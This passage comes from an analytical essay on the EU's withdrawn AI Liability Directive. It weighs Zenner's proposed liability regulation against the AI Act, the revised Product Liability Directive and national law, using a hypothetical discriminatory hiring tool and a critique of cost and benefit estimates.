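Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, defended the withdrawal. He said the Commission had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council", according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. He also cited the lack of agreement between Parliament and the Council, although the two had never begun to negotiate. He said the AI Act and the revised PLD already cover certain aspects of liability.

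Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of Voss's group, rejected the calls to revive the directive. She said the Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet" when they demanded more regulation, and that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. But parts of the Act do not apply yet, partly because of the 2026 amendment, on which Kokalari led Parliament's work.

In the debate, Voss instead proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would include mandatory tests before AI systems enter the market, a duty to report incidents, and liability requirements. Soares gives no details of the liability requirements, so it's unclear who would owe compensation to whom, or which courts would decide. Other countries would also need to agree to the plan, including the United States and China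 if it is to reach the largest developers. Even if it succeeded, it would not replace an EU law that helps the injured pedestrian sue in her own country.

### What a return would require

Members of Parliament have also called for a revival in a written question to the Commission, E-10-2026-003743, which the Commission does not appear to have answered publicly yet. On 10 November the liberal group Renew Europe published *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), about a seminar on gaps in EU law. The group's interest is notable because its members in the Internal Market Committee helped to reject the directive in 2025, but the seminar does not show that they support a new law.

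Parliament cannot bring back the withdrawn text by itself, because the Commission would have to make a new proposal. Parliament could request one under Article 225, as it did in 2020, but the Socialists and Greens hold well under half the seats and would need many votes from other groups. Kokalari's speech suggests that Voss would struggle to win the EPP's support. The Council would then have to agree, and there's little sign that the governments which resisted in 2025 have changed their minds.

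When the Commission announced the withdrawal, it said it would consider another proposal or a different approach. In July 2025, Parliament published a study that recommends a dedicated strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. Such a regime would protect victims more than the withdrawn directive would have, but governments that objected to easing the burden of proof would probably object even more to strict liability.

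Virkkunen's condition could also cause a long delay. She wanted the EU to implement the AI Act fully before it proposed new rules, and the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028. If the Commission takes the condition literally, it would propose a new liability law less than a year before the 2029 European elections, leaving Parliament and the Council little time to agree on it.

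## Why does Zenner say that the AI Act needs liability rules beside it, and is he right?

Zenner's main argument is that the AI Act tries to prevent harm but does not compensate people who are harmed. The Act aims to make AI systems safe before anyone uses them. In his undated CEPA article, which refers to the withdrawal, he points out that a safely developed system can still harm people. Authorities can fine companies that break the Act's rules, but a fine does not help the person harmed.

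The European Commission made the same point in its 2022 impact assessment, explaining that the AI Act would allow systems with some remaining risk onto the market, so harm would still occur and liability rules would have to determine who pays. The Commission also expected the prospect of paying compensation to give companies another reason to follow the safety rules.

This is correct, but it only shows that the AI Act needs liability law of some kind, and every member state already has some. To justify a new EU law, Zenner also has to show that national law and the revised PLD leave serious gaps, and that EU rules could fill them at a reasonable cost. He has a fairly good case on the gaps, at least for harm that isn't physical, but his economic claims are weaker.

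### Zenner's four demands

Zenner set out what he wants in CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025) and added details in his June interview with Simmons & Simmons.

He wants a regulation so that the same liability rules apply in every member state. In *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2021) doubted that Europe needs one regime for all AI. They argued that countries can learn from each other's different rules, and that further harmonisation would disturb the internal logic of national liability law. They would limit harmonisation to sectors that already have EU safety rules. Google and Vodafone supported the project, but the three academics take sole responsibility for the content. A month after they published, the Commission proposed the AI Act, which sets EU rules for recruitment and credit scoring,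 so their limit might now allow more harmonisation than they expected.

Governments may be harder to persuade. Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, reports that Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania had no procedure comparable to the early disclosure of evidence in the 2022 proposal. A regulation would leave them less room to adapt such a procedure to their own courts. In 2025, a CEPS task force planned a milder solution, with EU-wide minimum standards that complement national law. This resembles the 2022 proposal, which Zenner had criticised as too cautious because it merely complemented national regimes.

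His second demand is to reverse the burden of proof and make claims easier as the system's risk category under the AI Act rises. Prohibited systems would always trigger strict liability. Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, criticised the 2022 proposal for relying on the AI Act's idea of risk, since liability only matters once the harm has happened. This criticism also applies to Zenner's plan. If a chatbot in a low-risk category ruins someone's reputation, the victim may need just as much help as a victim of a high-risk system.

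Zenner also told Simmons & Simmons that companies find it hard to tell whether their products are high-risk or prohibited. If the burden of proof depended on the category, the two sides would probably argue first about which one applied.

The third demand is that companies along the supply chain be jointly liable, including the developers of foundation models (large models that other companies adapt for their own products). In his CEPA article, Zenner describes a start-up that adapts such a model and has to accept contract terms that make it liable for any harm. He would ban such unfair terms and assume that the liable companies owe equal shares.

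Buiten and colleagues agree that more autonomous systems shift control from users to producers, which supports Zenner's wish to extend liability to developers. Bertolini's study for Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, but would instead make a single operator responsible so that victims know whom to sue. If that operator were a small company, however, it might lack the bargaining power to recover money from its suppliers, which is the problem Zenner wants to solve.

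Finally, Zenner wants to cover harm that the PLD and national law leave out. He lists damage to professional property and intellectual property, violations of personality rights (which protect a person's reputation and image, among other things), discrimination and large-scale disinformation. Both companies and citizens could claim compensation. Much of this matches the list in the second impact assessment by Parliament's research service, which Inside Privacy's *The EU considers changing the EU AI Liability Directive* summarises. Disinformation is the most difficult item, because a false story can mislead many people without causing any of them a loss that a court could measure. Zenner doesn't explain who would bring a claim for it.

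### A hiring tool that discriminates

Suppose a retailer uses software to rank job applications. A small software firm built the tool on a large American developer's language model and sells it. In AI supply chains, the retailer is called the deployer and the software firm the integrator. The tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men. Thirty rejected applicants each suffer EUR 10,000 in damage, or EUR 300,000 in total.

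The AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, but its duties for high-risk systems only start in December 2027. After that, the applicants could complain to the national authority that supervises the market, which could impose a fine, but they would receive none of the EUR 300,000. The software's logs might help them sue, but the Act gives them no right to see the logs.

The PLD wouldn't help most of them either, because it covers only injury and damage to property or data. An applicant who developed a medically recognised psychological illness might try to claim under it, but it doesn't cover discrimination alone.

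The applicants therefore depend on national law, which puts them in a better position than Zenner suggests. EU equality directives already require courts to shift the burden of proof to an employer once an applicant shows facts that point to discrimination. The retailer probably couldn't avoid liability by blaming the software.

But the applicants still have to find those facts. Each knows only that she was rejected, and she needs information about other people's scores to find a pattern. The European Commission assumed that technical experts would cost victims an average of EUR 4,149 more in cases involving AI than in other cases. That is over 40 per cent of a EUR 10,000 claim. If all thirty shared one expert, the extra cost would fall to about EUR 138 each, but they would first have to find one another. Zenner similarly writes in his CEPA article that discrimination cases are usually low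 in value and hard to prove.

The equality directives also target the employer. To sue the software firm or the model developer, the applicants would need another legal basis, such as an ordinary fault claim in which they prove that company's own breach.

Suppose the EU has adopted joint liability and a court holds all three companies liable. The applicants collect the whole EUR 300,000 from the retailer. With equal shares, the retailer recovers EUR 100,000 each from the software firm and the developer, so each company ends up paying EUR 100,000. If the contracts leave all liability with the retailer, it recovers nothing and pays the full EUR 300,000. Zenner's ban on unfair terms is meant to restore the equal split.

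An equal split isn't always fair. If the retailer had tuned the tool on its own biased hiring decisions, the model developer would pay EUR 100,000 for the retailer's mistake. Buiten and colleagues argue that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost, which in that case is probably the retailer. Equal shares therefore make more sense as a starting point that a court can correct, and Zenner's word "assumptions" suggests he means them that way.

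Joint liability could also hurt the small companies he wants to protect. The applicants could demand the whole sum from the software firm, which would then have to recover the other company's share from a much larger business abroad. If the firm went bankrupt first, the money would come too late to save it.

### What has changed since Voss's 2020 draft

Voss's 2020 European Parliament draft would have given the thirty applicants nothing for the discrimination, which it left to other laws. It also concentrated on deployers such as the retailer, partly on the grounds that the deployer would often be the "first visible contact point" for the injured person.

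In his 2025 demands, Zenner shifts much of the attention to the companies that develop the models. This partly reflects a change in the technology. A company that runs a cleaning robot decides where and when the robot works, whereas a company that builds on someone else's language model may have little influence over how that model was trained. Parliament had already moved in this direction in October 2020, when it added backend operators and some immaterial harm. Other elements have hardly changed, since Voss's draft also asked for a regulation, joint liability and stricter rules for riskier systems.

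It's less clear how far Voss has moved. In his February 2025 consultation, he asked whether the directive should become a regulation, and gave immaterial harm as an example of how the 27 national systems differ, as Euronews (2025) reported. According to Nannini, Voss and Benifei recalled in an April letter that negotiators had left safeguards out of the AI Act on the promise that the liability directive would provide them. They asked for an updated proposal. Neither document shows that Voss supports all four of Zenner's demands.

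### Do the AI Act and the PLD already cover enough?

Insurance Europe, the European insurers' association, thinks the EU should at least wait. It argued in *Updated key messages on AILD* that the revised PLD already covers AI and that lawmakers should first see how it works.

This is a good objection when the harm is a physical injury. In his CEPS commentary, Zenner gives three examples of harm that he thinks existing law handles badly: a discriminatory hiring tool, a fatal error by a medical diagnosis system, and a generative AI tool that defames someone. The PLD covers the death if the diagnosis software was defective, and the developer of a defective model used as a component can also be liable. If a doctor made the final decision, the family can bring an ordinary fault claim over that decision. The other two examples support Zenner better, because the PLD doesn't compensate for discrimination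 or a damaged reputation as such.

Lagodinsky, a German Green member of Parliament, gives further examples in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025). He mentions damage to professional tools and harm from applications that private individuals write with generative AI. These are plausible gaps in the PLD, which excludes property used only for work and is aimed at commercial suppliers. He also mentions harm caused by inadequate instructions to users, but that example is weaker because courts already consider a product's instructions when deciding whether it is defective.

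National law may still cover a gap in EU law. Nannini reports that Czechia asked for court cases showing that new legislation was needed. The European Commission had none in 2022, and said this was because most of the difficult systems were not yet on the market. Zenner doesn't name one in his three texts either. The lack of cases makes the size of the problem hard to judge. It doesn't prove that existing law works, because people who can't identify the cause of their harm may never sue.

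National courts might also close some gaps. Nannini cites the scholar Rimkute, who expects claims over breaches of the AI Act to be influenced by the EU principle of effectiveness, which bars national procedures from making EU rights practically impossible to use. Nannini thinks that courts could reach results similar to those the 2022 directive intended, but unevenly across countries. Waiting makes more sense for injuries covered by the PLD than for discrimination or defamation, because lawmakers will learn little about those two harms from experience with the PLD.

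### Innovation and small companies

In his CEPS commentary, Zenner calls the claim that liability rules stifle innovation "the exact opposite of the truth". He argues that companies now face 27 liability systems and that one set of rules would reduce their legal costs.

Insurance Europe's *Key messages on AILD* predicted the opposite, that vague disclosure rules would increase litigation, raise premiums and discourage AI providers from innovating. The think tank ECIPE (2023) found that legal uncertainty significantly affects the creation of economic value in the EU, and used this to criticise the revision of the PLD. Zenner could use the same finding to argue for common rules, but it would support him only if his regulation removed more uncertainty than it created.

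The studies that Nannini summarises have mixed results. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that low or moderate liability costs encouraged product innovation, while very high costs could suppress it. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over medical devices could lead companies to develop safer devices but also to introduce fewer products in some categories. Neither study was about AI models. They suggest that Zenner is right to reject the idea that liability always harms innovation, but "the exact opposite" goes too far, especially for a plan that expands strict liability and the kinds of harm that can be compensated.

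Nannini agrees with Zenner that fragmentation hurts small companies most, but some of Nannini's evidence doesn't support this. He cites research showing that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, cut company profits by 8.1 per cent on average and small companies' profits by 8.5 per cent. He treats this as a preview of what fragmented liability rules would do. But the GDPR has one text for the whole EU, so the example suggests that a single EU-wide law can also be expensive for small companies.

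He also reports that compliance costs come to 2.5 per cent of turnover for small and medium-sized companies, against 1.8 per cent for large ones. The cost of legal advice on liability plausibly follows the same pattern, since a small company has fewer sales to spread a lawyer's bill over. But the figures don't show how much of the compliance cost comes from differences in liability law.

The number 27 is a maximum, since a start-up that sells in three countries mainly has to worry about three liability systems. Zenner also counts the 27 systems of court procedure, but a liability regulation would leave most of those in place. His plan would probably make the rules easier for a start-up to understand but make the start-up liable for more kinds of harm.

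### Where the EUR 498.3 billion comes from

Zenner supports his economic argument in the CEPS commentary by saying that new liability rules could bring the EU economic gains of up to EUR 498.3 billion. The figure comes from a study that Tatjana Evas wrote for Parliament's research service in September 2020.

*EPRS's New Study on Civil Liability Regime for AI*, a summary on the website AI-Regulation.com, quotes the study's main results. The study estimated that EU action on liability could generate EUR 54.8 billion by 2030 by increasing research and development in AI. With broader impacts included (fewer accidents, and effects on health, the environment and users), the estimate was about EUR 498.3 billion. Those broader impacts account for EUR 443.5 billion, or 89 per cent, of the larger figure.

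Zenner mentions in the CEPS commentary that the number includes broader impacts. The Simmons & Simmons interview omits this and presents the full sum as a reason why liability rules promote innovation and fair competition. The EUR 54.8 billion from research and development would suit that argument better.

Both estimates assume that the EU adopts a clear and coherent liability regime, but neither measures what a particular set of rules would achieve. The European Commission called the results "inconclusive" for this reason, although it accepted them as an indication of the possible order of magnitude. Both estimates also predate the revised PLD, which may deliver some of the expected benefits without any further law.

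The Commission's own estimate for easing the burden of proof was far lower, at EUR 500 million to EUR 1.1 billion in additional market value. It assumed 5 per cent growth in the part of the EU's AI market that it expected legal uncertainty and fragmentation to affect in 2025, which implies that this part was worth roughly EUR 10 billion to EUR 22 billion. The Commission based the 5 per cent on Deloitte's estimate for cross-border trade under a stronger package that included strict liability, so its estimate may be too high for the 2022 proposal.

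The two estimates measure different things, so the lower one doesn't refute the higher one, and neither is a forecast for the regulation that Zenner wants.

### Costs and insurance

Zenner told Simmons & Simmons that the directive, or a regulation in its place, would bring "no regulatory burden", because liability rules apply after harm occurs and don't require companies to change how they design or produce AI systems. This is true in the narrow sense that a company would not need a new licence or have to file another report.

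The Commission estimated that its 2022 proposal could add between EUR 200 and EUR 1,600 to a company's cost of defending a claim. It also expected companies to choose more transparent technology so that they could defend themselves more easily. Zenner hopes that common rules will increase investment in AI safety. If they do, companies will have changed their products without being required to make any specific change.

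He accepts that companies will probably need insurance but says that, according to the Commission, 85 per cent of all products and services on the EU market are already insured. The closest figure in the Commission's impact assessment is around 80 per cent, from a 2018 study for its evaluation of the old PLD. That is the share of manufacturers with liability insurance, not of products and services. The Commission also warned that companies using AI might be insured at a different rate.

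The Commission expected its 2022 proposal to increase liability premiums across the EU by only EUR 5.35 million to EUR 16.1 million a year. Its inputs, a 15 per cent increase on AI-related premiums of EUR 10.57 million to EUR 32.21 million, imply a rise of only EUR 1.6 million to EUR 4.8 million. But Zenner's plan would create several new grounds for liability, which that proposal did not, and existing policies may not cover them. Insurance Europe told the Commission that general liability policies usually cover material damage caused by AI. The retailer's EUR 300,000 bill for discrimination is a different kind of loss, and a manufacturer's policy for injuries and broken property might not cover it.
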